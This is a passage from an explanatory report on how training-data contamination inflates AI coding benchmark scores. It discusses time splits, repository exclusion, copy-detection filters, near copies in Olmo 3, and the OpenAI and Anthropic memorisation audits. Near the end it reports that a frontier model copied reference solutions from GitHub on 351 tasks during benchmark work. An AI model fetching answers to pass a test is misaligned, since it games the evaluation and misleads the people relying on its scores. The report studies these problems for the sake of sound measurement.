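A lab can also use dated tasks to estimate how much exposure has inflated its existing scores, by comparing the model's results on tasks from before and after the cutoff. As before, *p* and *q* are the model's pass rates on tasks it has not seen and tasks it has, and *c* is the share of the older tasks it has seen. If the older and newer tasks are equally difficult, the score on the newer tasks is *p*, and the gap between the two scores is the inflation, *c*(*q* − *p*). In that case, if the model passes 55% of the older tasks and 40% of the newer ones, exposure has added 15 points to the score on the older tasks. But if the newer tasks are harder by some amount *d*, the gap becomes *c*(*q* − *p*) + *d*, and the lab can't separate the two parts using the scores alone.

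*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), an early study of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, illustrates both the method and this difficulty. It tested the models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. Both sites had published problems for years before and after September 2021, when most of the models' training data ended. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 Project Euler problems published after that date.

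Harder puzzles might explain that result, so the researchers also counted how often each problem appeared in public code on GitHub. Among problems from before the cutoff, the models did better on those that appeared more often, even after allowing for each site's difficulty ratings. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised GPT-4's odds of success on these problems by 4.5% on Codeforces and 47.8% on Project Euler. For Codeforces problems from after the cutoff, the count made no difference to GPT-4's odds.

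A simple rise in difficulty would not obviously produce that pattern. However, newer problems had less time to spread across GitHub, which could weaken the relationship by itself. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden causes. A lab could do a similar analysis with better data by counting how often each fix appears in its own commits, reviews and session logs.

### What refreshed benchmarks have found

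Several groups now add new coding tasks regularly, partly to reduce the chance that models have already trained on them. Their results are less dramatic than those from 2023.

In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) collected 1,319 tasks from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. They tested OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these tasks and on the older SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 19.25% of the new tasks and 43.2% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

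Exposure probably doesn't explain all of that 24-point gap. The model came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included many fixes from early 2024, but its success rate showed no clear relationship with the issue's date. It solved 22.96% of the new tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of those from other repositories. Even in the familiar projects, it did only about half as well as on SWE-bench Verified. The new tasks may include more that are unclear or unusually hard, because Zhang, He and colleagues built them automatically, while human experts had screened the Verified tasks. The Verified answers had also been public for longer.

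Badertdinov and colleagues compared the scores of 13 model set-ups on tasks from January 2025 with their scores on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. This drop is more likely to be chance than a sign that the model had trained on the January tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives June 2024 as GPT-4.1's stated cutoff, so both groups of tasks should have been new to it unless some later data went into the model. The reported percentages fit groups of 117 and 105 tasks, and with groups that small, a difference of 4 points is well within the margin of error.

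LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests, reported that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on problems released after their cutoffs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had another model reword 400 of these problems without changing the solutions, and the decline largely disappeared. Similarly, when they tested models on research papers in mathematics and physics, most models did slightly worse at filling in words blanked out of abstracts if the papers came from after their cutoffs. But when an AI model wrote multi-step questions from the same collection of papers, eight models did about 2 points better on the newer ones.

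To find out why, the researchers took 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo2-7B-Instruct, and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for the fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the AI-written ones. Since the model had trained on all 40 papers, finding no before-and-after difference doesn't show that a model is free of exposure.

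In internal tests, the evaluator normally writes a fresh description of each task, and the model may not connect the new wording with a fix it saw in training. The lab could then see no drop in scores after the cutoff, even if the model had trained on every older fix. A model that can't make the connection gets no help from the old fix, so its score isn't inflated, but a slightly different prompt might allow it to make the connection.

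The Linux kernel may be the closest public equivalent to a lab's monorepo, since all its tasks come from one large codebase. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) gathered 534 kernel crash bugs. They split the bugs by whether developers committed the fix before or after the end of January 2025, the stated cutoff for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A bug counted as resolved if the crash stopped happening. Both models scored 5 or 6 points higher on the older bugs. Gemini's patches were also more often essentially the same as the developers' own on the older bugs (16.7%) than on the newer ones (13.6%).

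Huang and colleagues checked for obvious differences between the two groups. Most parts of the kernel appeared in both, and very small fixes were slightly more common among the newer bugs, which should have made that group a little easier. That strengthens the case for exposure, but the older group had only about 220 bugs and the newer one about 315, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 7 points. Their choice of date may also hide some of the effect. Kernel developers usually post patches to public mailing lists before anyone commits them, so models could have trained on some fixes from the newer group.

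Other comparisons point in different directions. *SIExBench* (2026) tests whether agents can repair code that exposes sensitive information. *EvoOtter* (2026) has models write tests that reproduce reported bugs, using tasks from SWE-rebench. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares programming languages and includes an older model, GPT-4o. Their results, alongside those for the kernel, are:

| Task | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
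|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel crashes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Kernel crashes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.9% | 61.8% |
| Exposed sensitive information | Qwen3.5-Plus | 34.3% | 32.1% |
| Tests that reproduce bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| Java programming | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 32.8% |

For Qwen3.5-Plus, which has no published cutoff, the dividing date is the model's release. GPT-4o's scores dropped sharply after the cutoff in Java, with a similar drop in Scala but not in OCaml or Haskell, where its scores were low throughout. *Perish or Flourish?* attributes this to the small amount of OCaml and Haskell in training data. A model with few examples to memorise gains little from memorisation before the cutoff, so its scores fall little afterwards.

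Research tasks are closer to what labs want to measure, but the evidence from them is thin. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings. Across 40 tasks grouped by difficulty, agents had no consistent advantage on findings from before the cutoff. With o4-mini, the average score on easy tasks fell from 64.6 before the cutoff to 42.1 after it, while on hard tasks it rose from 12.2 to 20.1. With groups this small, a substantial effect could go undetected.

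Many of these scores are also out of date. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Contamination could barely inflate a score that high, so a lab would need much harder tasks to see any gap.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

A model can do worse on newer tasks because its training data included little of the code they involve, even if it included no answers to the older tasks. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for 29 versions of software libraries, including features that changed between versions and features that stayed the same. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all had training cutoffs later than every version in the test, but they still did worse on the changing features, especially in the newest versions. Their scores on the stable features stayed flat. This is probably because programmers had written less code for the newest versions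 by the time the models were trained.

The same thing could happen in a lab that adopts a new training framework in June. A model with a cutoff at the end of June would have been trained on much more code for the old framework than for the new one, so its score would fall on July's tasks. The lab could mistake this drop for evidence that the model had seen the earlier tasks in training.

The cause of the lower score matters less if the lab only wants to forecast how well the model will do on next month's work. Engineers will still be using the new framework then, so the lower score is the right one to use whatever caused it. The cause matters more if the lab wants to know whether its older scores were inflated.

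Newer tasks can also be easier, which would hide any advantage a model gained from seeing older tasks in training. *EvoOtter* offers this as a possible reason for Claude Sonnet 4.5's better results after its cutoff. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on compiler bugs fixed after their release, but that group contained fewer medium and hard cases. Inside a lab, earlier models could already make a growing share of the changes, which would have a similar effect.

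The best reply to the difficulty problem is to give the same tasks to two models with different cutoffs. Suppose an older model's data ends in March and a newer model's ends in July, and the lab tests both on two groups of tasks:

| Model | Solutions from April to June | Solutions from August |
|---|---|---|
| Older (March cutoff) | 45% | 40% |
| Newer (July cutoff) | 70% | 50% |

All the tasks are new to the older model, so its 5-point drop suggests that August's tasks are slightly harder. The newer model drops by 20 points. Subtracting the 5 leaves 15 points that difficulty doesn't explain, if harder tasks affect both models about equally.

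Some of those 15 points could still come from the model's familiarity with the codebase as it was between April and June. To distinguish that familiarity from exposure to the fixes, the lab would have to look for signs that the model knows the fixes themselves.

Badertdinov and colleagues' results allow a small real comparison between two versions of DeepSeek-V3, one from December 2024 and one from March 2025. On the January tasks, the December version scored 19.1% and the March version 21.7%. On the March and April tasks, the December version scored 21.9% and the March version 21.3%. The March version therefore led by 2.6 points on tasks it might have seen and trailed by 0.6 points on the later ones. Exposure would produce a difference in this direction, but variation between repeated runs alone gives the 3.2-point difference a margin of almost 5 points. DeepSeek also doesn't publish its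 cutoffs, so it isn't certain that the March version trained on anything from January.

A small sample is an even bigger problem here than for a single score, because the calculation combines the errors from four results. With 20 tasks in each group, the 15-point figure in the example would have a margin of error of roughly 40 points. To distinguish that figure from zero, the lab would need about 160 tasks in each group, eight times as many as the four-week window supplied.

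## Keeping repositories out of training

A time split gives a lab a few weeks' worth of tasks, and most of them expire when the next model comes out. To use the same tasks for longer, the lab can try to leave their answers out of its training data. Deleting only the data-loader pull request would remove very little, because the merged fix is part of the codebase and every later snapshot contains it.

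Suppose the engineers merge the fix in July and the lab trains on a snapshot from each of the next 12 months. Deleting the pull request removes one record of the change but leaves 12 copies of the repaired loader. Labs usually remove duplicate files before training, but engineers will have edited the file a few times during the year, so three or four different versions might remain, all containing the fix.

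The lab could put the old loader back into each snapshot, but other code soon depends on the new one. For example, in September someone builds a dashboard that reads `documents_seen` from each checkpoint, and in October someone adds a test that resumes a run from an old checkpoint. If the lab restored the old loader, the dashboard would read a field that nothing writes, and a model could still work out much of the fix from the field's name.

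### One change, one repository, or everything derived from it

During the year, the fix also spreads beyond the loader. An engineer moves the counting code into a new class, `ProgressTracker`, and renames the variable. Another team copies the class into its own repository. Someone writes a help page on the company wiki about why old checkpoints need special treatment. Engineers open the loader in sessions with a coding model, and the lab uses an older model to write a training exercise based on one of those sessions. What remains in the training data depends on how much the lab excludes:

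| Where the fix appears | Exclude the change | Exclude the repository | Exclude everything derived from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Later snapshots, including `ProgressTracker` | Stays | Gone | Gone |
| The other team's copy | Stays | Stays | Gone if the lab finds it |
| The wiki page | Stays | Stays | Gone if the lab finds it |
| Session logs | Stays | Stays | Gone if the lab can link them to the repository |
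| The older model's exercise | Stays | Stays | Gone if the lab can trace its origin |

Developers who test on public benchmarks often exclude whole repositories, because they lose almost no training data by doing so. For example, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub and dropped all those from the repositories in two versions of SWE-bench. This removed about a dozen repositories, and the final training set still covered more than 45,000. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a similar project, also excluded every repository in SWE-bench Verified.

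The choice is harder for a lab, because the repositories that supply its test items may be the ones its engineers use most. If the lab uses a monorepo, excluding the repository could mean excluding most of the company's code. The lab would have to exclude particular folders instead, even though code in one folder routinely calls code in others.

To exclude everything derived from a repository, a lab needs records of where its training data came from. It could work through them in this order:

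1. Block the repository and its forks, which are copies that people develop separately.
2. Block the tickets, code reviews and documents that link to it.
3. Block every session log in which an engineer or a model opened one of its files.
4. Block the output of models that trained on any of this material, because they may pass on the answers.
5. Search the remaining data for copies that have no record of their origin.

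The third step can discard a lot of unrelated work because a single session may involve several repositories. If engineers open the loader's repository in 15% of their sessions, the lab loses 15% of its logs. The lab could instead cut only the passages that show the loader's files, but the coding model may explain the fix again later in the session.

For the fifth step, the lab has to search before it rewrites anything. *daVinci-Dev* used a large language model to summarise each pull request and expand terse commit messages such as "fix". This didn't affect its SWE-bench exclusion, which identified the tested repositories by name. But a lab that searches for matching text could easily miss a model's summary of a commit message, even if it would have recognised the engineer's original.

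### Matching files and fragments

Zhu and colleagues also searched for copied content, because software projects often include files from other projects. They used three filters.

The first compares whole files using SHA-256, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. The researchers flagged any training example with a file identical to a version in the test set from any point in the period the tests cover. In the data-loader case, this would catch another team's exact copy of the repaired file, but not if the team had edited one comment.

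The second filter looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. The researchers dropped any training example that shared 15 consecutive tokens of code with a reference change. This can catch a repaired function inside an otherwise different file, but it can't catch a fix shorter than 15 tokens. For example, a fix consisting only of `position = checkpoint["documents_seen"]` would have six tokens, counting each name, string and symbol as one.

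The third filter compares issue descriptions by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Zhu and colleagues excluded examples that scored above 0.5. Taking words as the elements, two bug reports with 40 different words each would have to share 27 of them to exceed the limit:

27 / (40 + 40 − 27) ≈ 0.51

This measure works badly when one text is much longer than the other. An incident report with 200 different words could quote the entire 40-word bug report and score only 40/200, or 0.2.

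*daVinci-Dev* used a different measure, the leakage ratio, to check two tests of short programming problems, HumanEval and EvalPlus. It divides the number of different 13-grams that a test item and a training sample share by the number in the test item:

leakage ratio = shared 13-grams / 13-grams in the test item

The developers took the highest ratio across all training samples and, after looking at examples with a lot of overlap, set the contamination threshold at 0.10. If the data-loader fix is 92 tokens long, it contains 80 13-grams (92 − 12). If those are all different and 20 of them also appear in a training document, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. A single shared run of 32 tokens, perhaps three or four lines of code, would produce those 20 matches. The training document's length doesn't affect the ratio, so the long incident report would score 1.0 for quoting the whole bug report.

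But renaming a variable can reduce the ratio to zero. If the 13th and 26th tokens of the shared run are different, the longest unchanged stretch is 12 tokens and none of the 20 matches survives. In real code, a variable name often recurs more frequently than that. These two lines from the fix contain exactly 13 tokens:

```
self.documents_seen += batch_size
checkpoint["documents_seen"] = self.documents_seen
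```

If another team changes `documents_seen` to `n_read` throughout, the longest unchanged sequence is four tokens. The code works as before, and a model trained on it can learn the same fix. The 15-gram and fingerprint filters would miss it too.

A lab could replace every variable name with a placeholder before comparing code. The original and the renamed copy would then match, but so would a lot of unrelated code that adds to a counter and saves it. The lab would have to review those matches or lose some harmless code. Placeholders also wouldn't help detect a ticket that explains the fix in English, or code that solves the problem another way.

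A lab that finds an overlap between its training data and a test after training can still drop the affected test items. *daVinci-Dev* removed 24 of HumanEval's 164 problems from its evaluation and left the training data unchanged. The remaining 140 problems were enough, but a lab that lost the same share of 41 hard research bugs would lose six, and replacing them could take months.

### Marker strings

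An evaluator can also mark files that should stay out of training by putting a long random string in a comment at the top of each one. The lab's filter then drops any file that contains the string. Several public benchmarks use such strings. A random string is better than a phrase such as "do not train" because it is very unlikely to appear in a file by accident.

This works only if the string stays with the code. An engineer who copies the counting function into another repository will probably leave the comment behind. A coding agent that reads lines 200 to 260 of the loader puts those lines into the session log without the top of the file. A diff normally shows only a few lines around each edit. If the lab splits long files before filtering, it will drop the first piece and train on the rest.

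Evaluators also tend to choose tasks after engineers have merged the fix, so any marker they add is missing from earlier snapshots and session logs. The lab could avoid this by marking whole repositories from the start, but it would have to decide early which ones it wants for testing.

### Near copies in Olmo 3's training data

A near copy conveys the same solution in different words or code. The renamed counting function is a near copy of the data-loader fix, and so is a clear explanation of the fix on the wiki. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for near copies of test problems in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data.

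The researchers searched in two stages. First, they used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and found the training texts whose embeddings were closest to each test problem's. Then they had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each pair contained the same task, or whether the training text included the test task as part of a larger one.

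Spiesberger and colleagues found near copies of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces. They say standard filters miss such copies because the text looks quite different from the test problem, even though the content matches.

The figures depend on the judge's accuracy, and counting a larger task that includes the test task as a match is fairly generous. But the researchers searched very little of the pretraining data, so they probably missed many near copies. Basic exercises and contest problems also circulate widely in different versions. An obscure bug in one company's data loader would have far fewer near copies, mostly from that company.

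The Codeforces results also show that a search for near copies has to look beyond the closest match. The judge found a near copy for 28% of the problems when it saw only the closest training text for each, and for more than three-quarters when it saw the closest 100.

This weakens an otherwise useful check by Zhu and colleagues. They embedded their Python training examples and all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then divided the tasks into five groups by each task's similarity to its closest training example. If leaked answers had helped the model, it should have done best on the most similar group, but it solved 25% of those tasks and 31% of the least similar ones. The researchers also read the ten most similar pairs and found common coding patterns but no leaked solutions.

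The check is reassuring about obvious leaks, but it could have missed a modest effect because, with 100 tasks in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 12 points. It also used only the closest match for each task. If near copies in pull requests are as hard to find as those in contest problems, many could have ranked below it.

Exact copies can also get through. Spiesberger and colleagues found about half of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, even though Olmo 3's developers had tried hard to remove duplicates. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and the researchers think the puzzles probably caused the increase. A lab that blocked a repository from pretraining could similarly let some of its code in by turning one of the repository's merged changes into a reinforcement-learning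 task.

### Higher scores on problems left out of training

Spiesberger and colleagues divided three tests in half to find out how near copies affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on near copies of one half, then tested it on both. MuSR includes murder mysteries that an earlier team generated from logical outlines. Spiesberger's team wrote new stories from the same outlines or changed details that didn't affect the answer. They reworded or rearranged the ZebraLogic puzzles. For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and generated different Python solutions, which they checked by running the test cases.

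Here, "seen" means the half whose copies were in the extra training. Where the researchers tried several kinds of near copy, the table gives the kind that raised the score on the seen half most:

| Test | Before | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half | Near copies, seen half | Near copies, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
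| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, near copies helped Olmo 3 as much as exact ones, and it improved just as much on mysteries it had not seen, which memory of particular answers can't explain. The mysteries all follow a similar design, and the training examples included worked reasoning from another model, so Olmo 3 probably learned a method for solving this kind of mystery.

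That method didn't seem to help on True Detective, another test with detective stories, where scores stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the improvement extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to a related one. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective both before and after, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

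Training on texts similar to the test items, but not near copies of them, didn't produce the same gains. MuSR scores stayed between 65% and 69%, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%. This suggests that the model needed examples of the same tasks.

The other two tests gave more mixed results. Near copies had almost no effect on ZebraLogic scores, and one combination of changes made the model worse. On MBPP, exact copies mainly raised scores on the seen half, while near copies raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points. Each half has only about 210 exercises, so some of that could be chance. Near copies of MBPP also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model seems to have learned something broader about short Python problems.

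The extra training in those experiments consisted entirely of copies. A second set of experiments used a smaller share of copies, based on the finding that about four in every 10,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples were near copies of any given MBPP exercise. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with near copies of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. They trained three models on this mixture and compared them with versions trained only on ordinary examples.

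After ten passes through the data, near copies raised scores by 13 to 17 percentage points on the seen mysteries and by 10 to 11 on the unseen ones. Part of Olmo 3's advantage on the unseen mysteries came from its comparison model's score falling from 57.4% halfway through training to 51.0% at the end. The two Qwen models gave clearer results because their comparison models improved with training.

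The researchers describe this dose as realistic, but ten passes over four near copies exposed the models to each seen mystery 40 times. Olmo 3 showed no advantage on unseen mysteries after five passes. A lab that trains once on a ticket and a renamed copy of the data-loader fix should expect a much smaller effect. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear what dose would matter for a much larger model.

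The MuSR results show that one method labs might use to estimate contamination can fail. Suppose a lab finds near copies of 20 of its 41 bugs in the training data. It compares the model's score on those 20 with its score on the other 21, sees no difference, and concludes that exposure didn't matter. In the MuSR experiment, the same comparison would have shown no difference even though training on the copies had added about 20 points to both halves.

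Those points aren't necessarily misleading. If next month's bugs resemble the ones in the test, a method the model learned from leaked fixes will help with them too, and the forecast will be about right. But if evaluators happened to favor an unusual kind of bug, the model may have become good at the test without becoming much better at research.

### The cost of leaving internal code out

A lab that excludes its internal code from training gives up useful data. Google's developers, for example, needed less back-and-forth with a model trained on the company's code.

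Research on public code suggests that a lab could exclude some repositories and still keep some of the benefit of training on its code, because a model can learn a lot about editing one project from changes to others. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, it solved 17.6% of SWE-bench Verified. When they trained it on two million pull requests from other repositories before fine-tuning it, it solved 30.6%.

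The benefit was smaller when the model's later fine-tuning was stronger. In *daVinci-Dev*, training on pull requests raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score from 38.0% to 46.4% when the fine-tuning was fairly weak, but only from 56.6% to 58.2% when it was strong. Both teams also started from Qwen models, whose original training may have included the tested projects. Neither team trained a comparison model with those projects left in, so we can't tell from their results how much excluding them lowered scores.

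Excluding a repository can also make the test less useful, because the lab is then testing the model on unfamiliar code. With the earlier numbers, the lab would measure a score closer to 30%, although the version its engineers use might pass 40% of new tasks.

### Reserving repositories, separate models and delayed data

A lab can compromise by reserving a few repositories for testing and training on the others. It can then reuse the same tasks for several generations of models, which makes progress easier to follow. But the best repositories to reserve are those that other teams rarely copy or discuss, and these may be nothing like the code central to the lab's research. They may also contain too few hard problems. If each repository produces two suitable bugs a year, five reserved repositories would take about four years to supply 41 bugs. In the meantime, engineers who work on those repositories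 would be using a model that wasn't trained on their code.

A lab can also train two models, as Google reportedly does, and keep internal code out of the one it sells. It can then compare them on old and new tasks. If the public model passes 30% of both, the two sets are probably about equally hard. If the internal model passes 55% of the old tasks but only 40% of the new ones, that would then suggest it was exposed to the old ones in training.

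The comparison works only if the public model is uncontaminated. Its developers would have to exclude employees' session logs and anything the internal model wrote, both of which are tempting training data. Maintaining two models also costs more, and the lab still needs new tasks for the internal model, which matters more for a safety threshold.

The lab could instead train on all its repositories as they stood six months ago and hold back everything newer, including reviews, tickets and session logs, until it has finished the evaluation. This is a time split with a much longer window. At the earlier example's rate of 20 usable tasks every four weeks, 26 weeks would supply 130 tasks instead of 20, and the margin of error on a score of 50% would fall from 22 points to about 9.

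The model would still have been trained on most of the codebase, so its score would reasonably predict how well it would perform inside the lab. It would have less information about recent changes, which would lower its score somewhat. The lab would also have to delay training on its newest session logs, which may be the most valuable because they show how engineers work with the lab's latest tools.

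For decisions about safety thresholds, delaying the data looks like the best of the three options because the lab can draw tasks from every repository, including those where the hardest research happens. The main risk comes after the evaluation, when the lab will want to train on the six months of data it held back. If it does, its engineers will be using a model trained on more data than the one it tested, so the lab should also test the updated model on tasks its engineers solved after the new data's cutoff.

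## Checking what a model recalls and how closely its patch matches

Searching the training data can miss copies of the data-loader fix, so a lab can also check the model's output for signs of the fix. The lab can question the model about the task without showing it the repository, or compare the patch the model wrote during the test with the reference change. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an audit of this kind for public benchmarks, and a lab could do the same with tasks from its own code.

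### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of them, from the web framework Django. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't an explicit requirement in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the remark that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django added it in 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information about Django's release notes.

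To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference change and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it knew. It could vary the instructions and questions, write the opening words of the other model's reply, and change its approach as it went. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in the strong cases. OpenAI then manually reviewed the strong examples it published.

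In one example, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 a task ID and a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and produced this check:

```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The hint didn't mention the password, but the reference change contains the same two lines as GPT-5.2's patch. OpenAI calls this the exact reference change, which slightly overstates the match, because GPT-5.2 recalled the lines more accurately than their position. It put the check at the start of the method, while Django's developers put it after some code that looks for the username under another name. GPT-5.2's version could therefore reject valid logins on a site that identifies people by email address.

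The Claude Opus 4.5 example is less convincing. When asked about a task from the astronomy package Astropy, the model quoted a comment and the code below it word for word. But the reference change deletes those lines, so Opus could have learned them from a snapshot of the repository taken before the fix. The quote shows that Opus knew the codebase in detail, but not that it had seen the fix.

The Gemini example is the strongest of the three. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task's ID, which is the project's name and a number. Gemini responded with details of the bug report, both changed lines, and their line numbers, none of which could be inferred from the ID.

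OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the SWE-bench Verified problems and solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. It also reported evidence that exposed models were more likely to pass because they knew details missing from the problem descriptions. But it didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled, so readers can't use the audit to correct a score.

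*Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports rates for its own version of this test, in which human experts reveal the bug report piece by piece. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more useful here because the higher one appears to include tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which an experienced maintainer might also do.

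### SWE-Bench Pro and its broken tasks

OpenAI also ran its audit on SWE-Bench Pro. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete reference change word for word. In February 2026 it recommended the benchmark as a replacement.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation for a different reason. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, some had misleading descriptions, and others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. An automated review with human oversight found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

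Broken tasks and contamination are separate problems, but a broken task can give a contaminated model an advantage. If a hidden test requires a name that the description doesn't mention, most correct solutions will fail, but a model that remembers the name can pass, as happened with `edit_only`. Such tasks are common. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, engineers added missing requirements to 119 tasks and discarded another 22 with the same fault. A lab that finds such tasks in its own test set should check which models passed them before repairing them.

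### Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview

For its Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic checked the model's patches for memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. It had already filtered its training data for test material, but still found signs of memorisation in all three versions. In one task, the model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to "recall" the reference change at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions.

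Anthropic used a Claude model to compare each patch with the reference change and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. The model looked for signs such as a distinctive comment that matched the original, or identical code where a programmer could have taken another approach. It was instructed to discount any overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway. A simpler program separately flagged patches that shared a lot of comment text with the reference change. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic treated the task as possibly memorised for all models.

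Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every possible threshold. At 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Its original leads were 13.1 points on Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual, so it still led by at least 6 points on each.

This is good evidence that memorised patches don't explain most of the lead, but the scores could still be inflated. When Anthropic relaxed the filter and put flagged tasks back, Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed about the same while the older models' rates fell. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

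Removing flagged tasks can also lower the score of a model that has memorised nothing. Suppose such a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the auditor wrongly flags ten of the passes because the fixes were short and obvious. The score falls to 50 out of 90, or 56%. A patch that closely matches the reference change will usually pass, so false alarms remove more passes than failures.

An auditor can make the opposite mistake if it trained on the same fixes as the model it is checking. It may treat a memorised fix as the obvious solution and so discount the match. A lab could reduce this risk by having people or another developer's model review a sample of the patches.

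Anthropic adds that the results agree with Mythos Preview's gains on internal benchmarks, which it describes as "not present in any training corpus". It doesn't explain how it established this in the card's discussion of contamination. If any of those benchmarks come from Anthropic's own repositories, its claim needs as much checking as the public scores.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the flagged tasks out of its headline results for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* is a coding benchmark that similarly compares agents' patches with reference changes.

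### Rewritten questions and an omitted benchmark

Anthropic used a different test for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Most of the question-and-answer pairs had appeared in Anthropic's training data. Staff rewrote 100 items so the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on memorised answers should have done worse on the new questions, but Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better. Anthropic concluded that memorisation had little effect, though the rewritten questions may have been slightly easier.

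MMMU-Pro is a test based on images from sources such as textbooks and university exams. Anthropic found many of these images in its training data and couldn't easily write equivalent questions for most of the test, so it left MMMU-Pro out of the card.

A lab could rewrite coding tasks too. In the data-loader case, it could make the loader read from several data sources and resume each one separately. A single `documents_seen` total would then fail the tests, but a model that understood the bug could still solve the task. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *PatchBench*, moving old security flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewriting the surrounding code so that the original patches no longer worked. This takes a lot of effort. The new task may also be harder, so the lab should give both versions to a model that could not have seen the original fix.

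### Signs of recall in a patch to internal code

Before treating a match as a sign of memory, the lab has to rule out run-time leakage, where the model finds the solution while working on the task. During the work on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. A lab that only compared patches could have mistaken those copies for memorised fixes.

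If the model couldn't have looked up the answer, arbitrary details in its patch are the best evidence that it recalled the engineers' fix. Suppose that fix waits 37 seconds before retrying its read of a damaged checkpoint, because of a quirk in a storage system that the lab has since replaced. Nothing in the prompt or repository explains the number. If the model also writes 37, it very probably saw the fix in training. The same is true if it reproduces an odd comment, such as a joke about the engineer who found the bug.

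Some bugs have only one sensible fix. If a loop stops one step too early, nearly every competent programmer will change `range(n)` to `range(n + 1)`, so a match between the model's patch and the original is very weak evidence that the model recalled it.

How much a matching detail matters depends on how often a model would write it with and without exposure. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented, and the last column assumes that the lab initially thought there was a 10% chance of exposure:

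| Matching detail | If exposed | If not exposed | Chance of exposure after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(n + 1)` | 95% | 90% | 10% |
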